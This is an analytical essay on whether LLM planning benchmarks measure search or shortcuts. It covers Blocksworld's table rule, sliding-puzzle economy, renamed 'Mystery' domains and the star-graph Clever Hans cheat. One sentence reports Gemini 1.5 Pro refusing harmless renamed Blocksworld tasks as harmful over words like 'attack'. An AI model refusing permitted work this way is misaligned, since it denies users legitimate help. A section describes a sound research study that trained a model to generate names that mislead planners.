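*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang, Que and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around constraints of this kind. Its 150 tasks cover five European cities and average more than 15 constraints each. An activity can start only after the previous one has ended and the traveller has had time to get there and through any queue. Many attractions and restaurants also have fixed entry times. The designers removed available slots to tighten the schedules, often until only one itinerary worked.

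The best model, GPT-5.2, produced a feasible itinerary for 32.67% of the tasks when given the information as text and 19.33% when it had to read screenshots of web pages. People reached 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

*WorldTravel* describes earlier benchmarks, including TravelPlanner, as collections of "greedy-solvable" subproblems. But the models in the 2024 TravelPlanner tests scored close to zero, so their results don't show that models pass the older tasks with simple rules and fail when those rules stop working. The two benchmarks also differ in their data, number of constraints and scoring, any of which could affect the results.

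A model that searches properly could also do worse on tight tasks, which leave fewer valid plans and require more steps, making a single mistake more likely to ruin the result. In *WorldTravel*, the average score across models fell from 36.3% on tasks with six or seven hard constraints to 3.4% on those with ten or eleven. If each constraint were just another independent chance to make a mistake, extrapolating from the first figure would give about 20% for the larger tasks. The steeper fall suggests that the constraints interact or that the larger tasks are harder in some other way, but it doesn't show what the models were doing on the smaller tasks.

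The benchmark measures coupling by the number of activities with fixed entry times. On the 30 tasks with the most such activities, GPT-5.2 scored 36.67%, slightly above its overall result. Giving it all the timing information in a structured list did not change that score. With so few tasks, the small advantage could be chance, but the result gives no sign that GPT-5.2 relied on a rule that fails when coupling is tighter. A better test would compare pairs of trips that have the same places and number of constraints and differ only in whether one choice can block another.

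## Rules that always produce a valid plan: the Blocksworld case

In the travel tasks, a rule that makes one choice at a time fails when an early choice rules out a later one. That never happens in Blocksworld, a planning domain where the task is to rearrange towers of blocks on a table by moving one block at a time. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and it can go onto another uncovered block or onto the table, which has room for all of them. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, describe Blocksworld as by far the most common example in AI planning research since the 1960s.

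One short rule solves every solvable Blocksworld task: put every misplaced block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. A block is misplaced unless it and everything below it already match the goal.

Sussman's anomaly is a famous problem with three blocks. C is on A, B is alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. All three blocks are misplaced. The table rule moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B, and these three moves are the fewest possible. The problem causes trouble for planners that treat "A on B" and "B on C" as separate goals. Such a planner has to undo whichever goal it achieves first in order to achieve the other, but the table rule never runs into this conflict.

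### Why the rule always works

Any block on top of a misplaced block is also misplaced. A tower that contains a misplaced block therefore has one at the top, where the solver can reach it. Since the table never fills up, the solver can keep moving these blocks to the table until each one stands alone and the remaining towers contain only blocks in place.

The solver then builds each tower from the bottom up. Until the goal is complete, the lowest missing block of any unfinished tower belongs directly on top of a block already in place. Nothing covers that spot, because every misplaced block is now on the table and no other block belongs there. Each step puts one more block in place, so the process must end at the goal.

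The same argument limits how much longer the plan can be than the shortest one. Gupta and Nau (1991) point out in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that every misplaced block has to move at least once, and that the rule moves it at most twice, once to the table and once to its final position. If m blocks are misplaced, the shortest plan takes at least m moves and the rule takes at most 2m.

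Some tasks reach this limit. Suppose each of n blocks A₁ to Aₙ sits on its own block Bᵢ, and the goal is to have each Aᵢ on a different block Cᵢ, which is uncovered and on the table. The shortest plan moves each Aᵢ straight to Cᵢ, which takes n moves. The rule first puts every Aᵢ on the table, so it takes 2n moves. Its validity score is 100% and its plan quality is 0.5. Many benchmarks count lifting a block and setting it down as separate actions, which doubles both totals and leaves the ratio unchanged.

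The limit applies only if the solver leaves correctly placed blocks alone. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) includes a Blocksworld program written by a DeepSeek model that first moves every block to the table, even those already in place. This version also always produces a valid plan, but the plan can be far longer than necessary. If 20 blocks are already stacked correctly and one more has to go on top, the program takes 39 moves instead of one.

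### Finding the shortest plan

A small change to the rule, moving a block straight to its final position whenever possible, fixes the Aᵢ example. McCarthy (1987), in *Heuristics for the blocks world*, lists this among several moves that a solver "might as well" make immediately, because they never make the plan longer. McCarthy also gives the simplest problem that his rules do not resolve. A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have C on B and A on D. A and C each cover the other's destination, so one has to go to the table first. Either choice leads to a three-move plan, while the original table rule takes four moves.

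Gupta and Nau call this kind of situation a deadlock. In larger tasks, many deadlocks can overlap, and the plan's length depends on which block is moved aside. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) describes a task with six deadlocks. Moving one block to the table breaks three of them, while each of the other candidates breaks only two. Yet every plan that moves that block to the table takes at least 16 moves, and the task can be solved in 15 without doing so.

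Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large task. The proof converts a network of one-way links into a Blocksworld task in which every loop becomes a deadlock. Finding the fewest blocks to move aside is then the same problem as finding the fewest links to cut so that no loops remain, which researchers already knew was hard. Finding a valid plan that need not be the shortest, by contrast, takes time proportional to the length of the task description.

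### A perfect score without search

The table rule works from any arrangement of the blocks, so no legal move can put the goal out of reach. A solver therefore never needs to back out of a dead end, and it can get a validity score of 100% without comparing possible moves. The task description usually lists the facts in scrambled order, so the solver still has to work out which blocks form each tower and keep track of them as they move. These skills are useful, but they don't involve search.

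Scoring plan quality as well as validity exposes the rule only on suitable tasks. Slaney and Thiebaux (1996), in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, ran several simple methods on large problems, handling ten thousand blocks in a second. On average, the plans were much shorter than the worst case of twice the optimum. The results led to a conjecture that, as the number of blocks grows, the simplest method might do as well on average as an optimal planner. If so, even plan length could hardly distinguish the two on a benchmark of large random tasks.

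Some recent tests have a similar weakness. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro had to collect blocks from many towers and stack them in a given order. In the main version, no tower contained more than one of the wanted blocks, and the blocks covering them had no assigned destination. The shortest plan then clears each wanted block in turn, by moving whatever is above it to the table, and adds it to the new tower. This clearing rule closely resembles the table rule. Gemini found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 wanted blocks, whereas LAMA, a general-purpose planning program, had difficulty at about 25. A short program that applied the clearing rule would also beat LAMA here, so the comparison is weak evidence that Gemini was searching.

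Another version put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that clearing one could disturb the other. Gemini's validity score stayed at about 58%, but the share of tasks it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on a less efficient clearing heuristic. This is close to direct evidence of a model using a rule that always works but wastes moves. The comparison is somewhat uncertain, though, because the paper also describes Gemini's successful plans in the main version as strictly optimal, which is hard to reconcile with 58% valid and 21% optimal.

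Gemini's reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens for each additional step in the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this as the model simulating the task step by step, but they can't rule out that it repeatedly applied a pattern. Either explanation fits the steady growth better than a search through many alternatives would, because a search would usually make the reasoning grow faster.

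### Scoring legality, completion and economy separately

Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used a different puzzle to measure what a validity score leaves out. The solver slides numbered tiles into order on a 4×4 board with one empty cell. Some boards also had one to three blocked cells. Seven models had to write a complete solution in one response, without tools or feedback, and the prompt asked for the shortest solution.

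The main test used 320 boards, 20 for each combination of blocked cells (zero to three) and shortest solution length (10, 20, 30 or 40 moves). A harder set of 80 boards needed 50 or 60 moves. Each model tried every board three times, and together the models produced 8,400 plans.

To measure economy, the researchers needed to know the length of each board's shortest solution. They built each board backwards from the solved position, using only moves that increased the sum of the tiles' distances from their final cells. A move shifts one tile by one cell, so it can reduce this sum by at most one. If a board was built with 40 backward moves, its sum is 40, and reversing those moves solves it in the fewest moves possible.

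The scoring has three parts. Execution is the share of plans that are executable, and coordination is the share of those executable plans that end at the goal. The validity score is execution multiplied by coordination. Economy is the average quality of the successful plans.

| Model | Execution | Coordination | Validity score | Economy | Shortest possible plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 26.7% |
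| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.81 | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 0.56 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 0.54 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.63 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 0.62 | 0.8% |

The top three models can be separated by economy but not by validity. The gap between validity and economy widens on longer tasks. Astra's economy fell from 0.82 on 30-move boards to 0.63 on 40-move boards. On the harder set it was 0.45, with an average of 71 unnecessary moves, though every plan still reached the goal.

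Economy alone is misleading because it excludes failures. Luna's successful plans were more economical than Sol's, but Luna failed far more often. Its successes also came disproportionately from shorter boards, although its plans were still more economical when Cheng and Ling compared boards of the same length.

These results don't show how the models found their plans. People often solve sliding puzzles by putting a few tiles in place at a time, which reliably reaches the goal but by a long route. A model using a similar method would get perfect validity and declining economy, as Astra did, but so might a model that searched for a short solution and accepted the first one it found. Each board in the study also has a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its final cell. Many ordinary boards require moving a tile away first, so the study provides little evidence of how well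 the models handle necessary detours.

### Adding a constraint

Another way to test for the table rule is to forbid something it needs. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds one-sentence constraints to familiar planning tasks in a benchmark called CoPE. The benchmark covers Blocksworld and a game about finding a coin in a house, with 100 handwritten constraints for each. The researchers encode each constraint in the task's formal rules, so the checker rejects plans that break it.

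The constraints fall into four categories, depending on whether they change the starting state, the goal, the permitted actions or the states a plan may pass through. The table rule still produces valid plans under many of them.

| Example from CoPE | Effect on the table rule |
|---|---|
| The red, blue and yellow blocks start on the table | Still works, because it works from any start |
| All three blocks must end on the table | Still works, because it works for any possible goal |
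| Do not stack block 1 on block 2 | Still works whenever a valid plan exists |
| After moving the red block, move the yellow block immediately | Can fail |
| No stack may be taller than one block | No valid plan exists for the example task |

The ban on stacking block 1 on block 2 is harmless because the rule only moves blocks to the table or to their final positions. It would make the forbidden move only if the goal required block 1 on block 2, and in that case no plan could succeed unless the blocks were already in place.

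The constraint on the red and yellow blocks does break the rule. In the example, red is on blue, yellow is beside them, and the goal is to have blue on red. The rule puts red on the table and then stacks blue on it, without touching yellow. A valid plan has to pick up yellow between those two steps, although yellow can go straight back on the table.

On the 100 Blocksworld tasks, DeepSeek-R1's validity score fell from 91% without constraints to 54% with them. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 69% to 27%, and Qwen3-32B from 61% to 28%. These are older open models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. Much of the drop may come from difficulty understanding and applying the extra sentence that states the constraint, rather than from the models losing a table rule they had relied on. In the paper's second set-up, the models only translated each task into PDDL, and an ordinary planning program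 then searched for the plan. That program doesn't depend on the table rule, but DeepSeek-R1's score still fell from 69% to 40%. The model lost about two fifths of its score in both set-ups.

A constraint that directly prevents the rule from working would be more informative. Suppose A is on B, while C and D are alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and A may never touch the table. The table rule fails because its first move puts A on the table. A solver can instead move A to D, which leaves C clear for B, then move B to C and A back onto B.

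When one rule stops working, however, another simple rule may replace it, so the solver may still not need to search. In this example, "park A on a block that isn't part of the goal" is enough. Gupta and Nau prove a similar result for a table that can hold only a few towers. If there is room for at least three, a solver can pile all the blocks into two temporary towers and move them back and forth until the next one it needs is on top. The plans are longer but still easy to find. If the blocks also vary in size and a larger one can't go on a smaller one, the domain includes the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Its shortest solutions grow exponentially with the number of pieces, but a well-known rule solves it without search.

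### Is a rule that always works a shortcut?

Someone who can solve every Blocksworld task has mastered Blocksworld, even if they never look ahead. Calling their method a shortcut seems as unfair as saying that a person who uses column addition can't really add.

This objection is right for claims about Blocksworld itself. The table rule relies on the table having room for every block, which is part of the rules of the task. A robotics company that only needs to rearrange blocks and doesn't mind some wasted moves can trust a score of 100%.

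Finding rules like this is a research goal called generalised planning. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program that solves every task in a domain and to prove that it does. The proof checker Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of the 13 domains. A program with such a proof is much stronger evidence of competence than a high score on a sample of tasks.

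The proofs also show that whether a strategy always works depends on the set of tasks. In one domain described by Stein and colleagues, a man has to collect spanners and use them to tighten nuts at a gate. A simple strategy is to walk to the gate, picking up every spanner on the way. This always works on the standard tasks because the generator puts all the places on a single one-way path, with the usable spanners along it. The formal rules of the domain don't require this layout. If the path branched, the man could take the wrong branch and miss the spanners for good. The strategy is therefore complete for the generator's tasks but a shortcut for the wider set of tasks that the rules allow. To prove that a program always works, Stein and colleagues have to state these restrictions.

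The objection fails when people use the score to support a broader claim. A perfect Blocksworld score doesn't show that a model looks ahead, since the table rule earns one too. It also doesn't show that the model can plan in other domains, because few of them have anything like the table. In Blocksworld, any block can safely go on the table at any time, and every move is reversible. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the player can't pull a box back out of a corner, so one careless push can make the goal impossible.

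A model that can find a suitable rule for each new domain has a more general ability. The 12 proofs are evidence of that ability, though all concern commonly used benchmark domains. But finding a rule is different from carrying one out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the proofs, solved only 83.5% of the sliding puzzles in the main test when it had to write out every move itself.

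## Familiar names and familiar domains

A model that clears every misplaced block to the table may have worked out this rule from the task description, or it may have recognised the task. Blocksworld appears so often in textbooks and papers that the model's training data probably included many solved examples, and words such as "unstack" and "table" make the task easy to identify. These words also hint at a solution, since "unstack" suggests removing blocks from the top of a tower and "table" suggests somewhere to put them. A model trained on similar puzzles could write a plausible plan while making little use of the stated rules.

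Bohnet and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Gemini 3 Pro. In a summary of its reasoning, the model described, almost from the start, stacks to clear, although the shuffled facts in the task don't show any towers. The researchers think it probably took the idea of stacks from prior knowledge of Blocksworld.

Researchers test for this kind of recall by obfuscation: they replace meaningful names with arbitrary ones and leave the logic of the task unchanged. A model's score should fall if it depends on recognising the words.

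### One action under two sets of names

The table shows two versions of the action of putting down a block. The first is from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a collection of planning tasks for language models. The second uses the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version of the same domain.

| | Ordinary names | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | put down x | succumb x |
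| Must be true before | holding x | pain x |
| Becomes true | x is clear, the arm is empty, x is on the table | province x, harmony, planet x |
| Stops being true | holding x | pain x |

As long as no two old names receive the same new name, the match extends to whole plans. The two versions have the same starting state except for the names. If an action's requirements hold in one version, they also hold in the other, and the resulting states again differ only in their names. Since this holds at every step, every valid plan in one version corresponds to a valid plan of the same length in the other.

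A classical planner ignores the meanings of the names, so it treats the two tasks as identical. The table rule also works equally well in both. A solver can still "succumb" every misplaced block and then rebuild the towers, but it has to work this out from the listed effects rather than from the names.

### Mystery Blocksworld from 2022 to 2024

PlanBench first appeared in 2022. Its main Blocksworld test has 600 tasks, each with three to five blocks and a shortest plan of 2 to 16 steps. The name "Mystery" comes from an older planning domain by Drew McDermott. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes two kinds of disguise. A deceptive disguise uses real words with unrelated meanings, as in the table above, and a randomised one uses strings of letters and digits.

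| Model | Ordinary names | Deceptive words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The GPT-4 scores come from a later version of that paper by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), who put one solved example in each prompt. A version of the benchmark paper, *PlanBench* (2022), concludes from the drop that GPT-4's original score was more likely due to pattern matching, because changing the names should not have affected reasoning.

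The o1-preview scores come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested the model without giving it an example. The paper also tested ten models that lacked o1's long reasoning phase. The best of these on ordinary names, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks with those names but only 5 of the 600 in Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the renamed tasks as harmful, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

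In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. They expected a model that could combine translating with planning to improve a lot, but GPT-4's score rose only to 10%.

o1-preview, by contrast, kept more than half of its score under deceptive words. Its average time per task rose from 40 seconds with ordinary names to 83 with deceptive words and 111 with random strings. The last increase is hard to interpret because the random-string version also switched the prompt from plain English to PDDL. Even with ordinary names, GPT-4 had done worse in PDDL, solving 106 tasks compared with 210 in English. o1-preview's score also dropped outside Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that it fell from 94% to 52% on a parcel delivery domain with random names.

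### Frontier models against classical planners

PlanBench tasks are tiny by current standards. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) compares language models with classical planners on 360 larger tasks, 45 from each of eight domains in the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks and Sokoban, as well as collecting spanners, running a lift and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The researchers generated new tasks to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers.

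Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Second as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
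| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition. When random strings replaced the names, it came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu. The collapse in performance that Valmeekam and colleagues saw in 2023 no longer happens to the strongest models, and newer models are now available.

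Task difficulty may explain much of GPT-4.1's fall from 20 to zero, even though the fall looks like the old pattern. If a model can solve only the easiest 20 tasks, a small drop in performance is enough to bring it to zero. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* that on puzzles with just four blocks, GPT-4.1 scored 92% with ordinary names and 18% with Mystery words.

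The losses also differ between domains. In Blocksworld and Sokoban, both famous puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 29 solved tasks to 3 and GPT-5 from 36 to 19. In the sandwich and spanner domains, DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 71 to 62 and GPT-5 from 83 to 71. If the models had been recalling how to solve the famous puzzles, one would expect larger losses there. But plans in the sandwich and spanner domains repeat the same few actions, so unfamiliar names would probably cause less trouble in those domains anyway.

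Random strings do not always hide the domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning for signs of leaked knowledge and found that the model often identified a renamed domain from its structure. For example, it recognised a grid with pushable boxes as Sokoban. It did so consistently in Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (a delivery domain) and Floortile (a tile-painting domain), but never in the other four domains.

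With random strings, the model solved seven fewer tasks both in the domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in those it did not (134, down from 141). If its score had depended on recalling the domain, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of domains differ in other ways and a model may recognise a domain even if its written reasoning does not show it, but it gives no sign that the score depended on recall.

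Gemini 3.1 Pro also used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. It might have solved some of the tasks it failed if the limit had been higher.

### The same towers as a graph

Bohnet and colleagues went beyond changing names and rewrote their Blocksworld tasks as puzzles about a graph, a set of points, or nodes, joined by links, to hide that the tasks involve towers. The table becomes a root node R, and each block becomes a node. If block 7 is on block 4, the graph has a link from n4 to n7. The hand becomes a transfer node T, which can have only one outgoing link. Putting down a block becomes "attach to root", which removes the link from T to the node and adds one from R. Each of the four block actions has exactly one matching graph operation, so the shortest plan stays the same length.

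This wording is more familiar than Mystery Blocksworld's. The prompt introduces the graph as a hierarchical data structure and uses words such as "root", "leaf" and "detach", which are common in programming and describe what the operations do. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can plan without verbal cues than Bohnet and colleagues suggest.

Gemini 3 Pro solved about as many tasks in either wording. The numbers in brackets are plans of the shortest possible length.

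| Test | Tasks | Valid as blocks | Valid as a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wanted block in a tall tower | 48 | 13 (13) | 14 (14) |
| One wanted block in every tower | 43 | 14 (9) | 13 (5) |
| Towers, heights and wanted blocks all increase | 33 | 16 (16) | 14 (14) |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results, where the block version's validity score on the second test is well below the 58% mentioned earlier.

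The totals in the last row are similar, but the two versions give very different results when the tasks are split by plan length. The model solved all 15 tasks whose shortest plan had at most 422 steps when they were described as blocks, but only 8 of them when they were described as graphs. Of the 18 tasks that needed more than 500 steps, it solved one as blocks and six as graphs. Familiar wording seems to have made the model more reliable on the shorter tasks without helping on the longest. With so few long tasks, the graph version's advantage on them could easily be chance.

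Many of the failed graph plans were probably close to correct. In the last test, 12 of the 19 had the same number of steps as the shortest valid plan. A model that could not follow the procedure at all would be unlikely to match that length so often, so errors in one or two steps are a more likely cause.

### Names chosen to mislead

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. The small model proposed a new vocabulary for a task and received a reward when DeepSeek-V3.2 then produced a bad plan. A solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution.

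The researchers compared these names with random English words and with deceptive names that the same small model produced before training. They used Blocksworld and two simple grid tasks, one where the solver has to walk to a particular object and one where it has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The table gives validity scores for a single attempt without feedback.

| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random words | Deceptive, untrained | Trained to mislead |
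|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Walk to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Walk to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |

Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models rely too heavily on commonsense names, but the door task suggests that a drop can have another cause. Random words hide the familiar vocabulary completely, yet DeepSeek-R1's score fell by only 10 percentage points. The trained names lowered it by another 59 points without hiding any more vocabulary, so most of the drop must have come from the meanings of the new names. Such names can mislead a model even if it did not use a shortcut on the original task.

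The way the model failed also supports this. When the trained names caused DeepSeek-R1 to fail on the walking task, its output was no longer than when it succeeded, so it had not run out of room. But it used only about 4 self-correcting words such as "wait" per task, compared with about 34 when the names did little harm.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each misleading name in the walking task meant. It recovered most of the meanings, including those from vocabularies it had failed to plan with, and it planned well once the task used its own translations. The results for Blocksworld were similar but somewhat weaker. So the model could work out the rules from the renamed text, but often failed to do this while planning. GPT-4 in 2023 may have had a further weakness, since giving it the translation barely helped. The two tests differ slightly, though, because GPT-4 still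 had to apply the translation itself.

### Lost recall or a heavier burden

*PlanBench* assumes that changing the names in a problem should not affect a solver that reasons. It doesn't affect classical planners, but it does affect people. A chess player who had to call the bishop a rook and the rook a pawn could still look ahead, but would play more slowly and make more mistakes. The 2023 study by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues includes a human baseline only for ordinary names, so it does not show how much worse people would do on Mystery Blocksworld.

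Comparing tasks of equal plan length can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the only effect of unfamiliar names is to lower the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 90%, and errors are independent. The validity score would then fall from 96% to 81% on two-step plans and from 72% to 19% on 16-step plans. A model that had lost its only way of solving the task would fail on the short plans too.

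By this test, the older models' results fit the recall explanation better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report that models without a long reasoning phase struggled with even the smallest Mystery tasks. The two o1 models did well on short plans and got worse as the plans grew, which is more consistent with unfamiliar names making each step harder. This evidence is only suggestive, because longer plans are harder whatever names are used.

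In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi controlled for length by renaming the same 40 Blocksworld tasks in stages. They report that Qwen 2.5-72B scored 67.5% with ordinary names, 47.5% with half of them replaced by meaningless tokens and 40% with all of them replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same, so the fall must come from the vocabulary, but it could reflect either lost recall or the extra burden of handling unfamiliar names. The additional failures were malformed actions and actions whose requirements did not hold. The checker also rejected any action name that was not in the renamed task, so some of the fall may be copying errors. The model had to return only the final plan, in at most 2,048 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

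A larger reasoning budget would be a more direct test. If a model's score on renamed tasks climbs towards its ordinary score as its token limit rises, the familiar names mostly reduced the amount of reasoning it needed. If the score levels off well below that, the names supplied something the model could not work out. None of these studies varied the limit while keeping the model and names fixed. They show only that models use more tokens on renamed tasks, which both explanations predict, because a model that can no longer recall a procedure also has to reason for longer. However, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati suspected that o1-preview had a cap on its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

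The choice of new names matters too. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave the open model QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. The model scored 96% with ordinary names, but between 5% and 47% with the replacements. It scored 35% with the original Mystery words. Scores were lowest when the new names made sense together, such as "plant" and "harvest", and higher when they did not. All the replacement sets hide the word "unstack" equally well, so lost recall cannot explain the large differences between their scores.

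Neutral names seem to be the fairest control because they remove the familiar meaning without adding a false one. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tests three replacements for names in the written rules of games: numbered placeholders, dictionary words and random strings. The dictionary words were meant to be neutral, but nouns such as "chair" and "forest" have meanings of their own.

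But neutral names can fail as a control in the opposite way, because a model may still recognise the puzzle. One of the 15 sets of names that Kharlapenko and colleagues used consisted of random strings, and QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld. It then reasoned for only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for successful solutions under other names. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included a similar version. A designer who wants neutral names therefore has to generate new ones and check the model's reasoning for signs of recognition.

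Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined the patterns of activity that represent each action inside the model. During the first 7,000 or so tokens of reasoning, the patterns for the same action under different names grew more alike. The researchers then inserted patterns from late in successful solutions into the early part of new attempts. This improved accuracy, by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names. Adding random noise in the model's early layers also helped slightly, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings of the words. That would be hard to explain if the only problem were a missing memory of Blocksworld.

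A score that stays high after renaming is easier to interpret than one that falls, because familiar words cannot have produced it, but it does not show that the model searched for a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 spanner tasks when random strings replaced the names, and it never identified the domain. However, picking up every spanner solves the standard layout under any names. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that the model often used another simple strategy, moving every block to the table before building the goal.

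## Shortcuts a model learns from its training examples

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned to move every block to the table from examples in its training data, but outside researchers have no easy way to check. They instead train smaller models on tasks they design, so that they can watch a shortcut form. The simplest of these tasks is the star graph, in which a model can get most of each answer right during training without learning to make the one decision that determines whether the whole answer is right.

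### One choice, then a forced path

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) as a minimal test of whether a model can look ahead. Several arms of equal length lead out from one start node and never meet. The model receives the list of edges in random order, the start node and a target node at the end of one arm. It must output the arm that ends at the target.

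Suppose the start is node 7 and there are three arms: 7→3→12→20, 7→9→4→16 and 7→15→8→11. If the target is 16, the answer is 9, 4, 16. This is easy to find by working backwards, because the only edge into 16 comes from 4, and the only edge into 4 comes from 9, which is next to the start. Working forwards means following several arms to their ends, because nothing about 3, 9 or 15 shows where its arm leads.

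A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. In the standard training method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each piece after seeing the correct earlier ones, even if it would have got them wrong itself.

| Node to predict | Earlier nodes the model sees | Simplest way to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Trace the arm back from 16 |
| 4 | 7, 9 | Find the edge that leaves 9 |
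| 16 | 7, 9, 4 | Find the edge that leaves 4 |

Only the first prediction requires choosing an arm. For each later one, the model can ignore the target and look up the correct previous node, which it is given, in the edge list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that took its cues from the questioner.

The cheat also makes the first node harder to learn. Learning to predict the later nodes could have taught the model to trace an arm back from the target, but once it can predict them by lookup, they no longer provide that training. Only the first node still does, and predicting it correctly takes a whole chain of backward lookups. If one link is wrong, the output is effectively random, so a half-learned method does no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the number of chains a model might have to try grows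 exponentially with the length of the arm. Ten candidate operations at each of five steps, for example, would give 100,000 combinations.

### 84% of nodes, 20% of paths

In a graph with five arms of five nodes each, not counting the start, a model that has learned only the cheat chooses the first node at random and is right 20% of the time. Each of the other four nodes is determined by the one before it, so the model always gets them right when it is given the correct earlier nodes. Its average accuracy per node is (0.2 + 4)/5, or 84%. With arms of 20 nodes, the same model would reach 96%.

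When the model writes the path by itself, nobody corrects a wrong first node. The model follows whichever arm it has entered to the end, so only 20% of whole paths are correct. The other 80% are executable, because they use real edges, but they stop at the wrong node. A checker rejects them, so the validity score is 20%. The cheat therefore inflates the accuracy per node during training, but the low validity score reveals it.

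Bachmann and Nagarajan found this pattern in a small transformer, in the pretrained model GPT-2 Large and in Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, yet on new graphs they did about as well as choosing an arm at random. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this happened even on graphs with two arms of four nodes each. To test for the cheat directly, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models the first node of a randomly chosen arm. The models then followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

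Two changes to the training helped. When the researchers asked for the path in reverse, from the target to the start, even models trained from scratch could solve the task, because each lookup was then a step of the real solution. The researchers also tried hiding all the earlier nodes, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but it worked on some of the easier graphs. In the case they examined most closely, the model learned the nodes nearest the target first, as it would if it were working backwards.

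### Remedies from 2025

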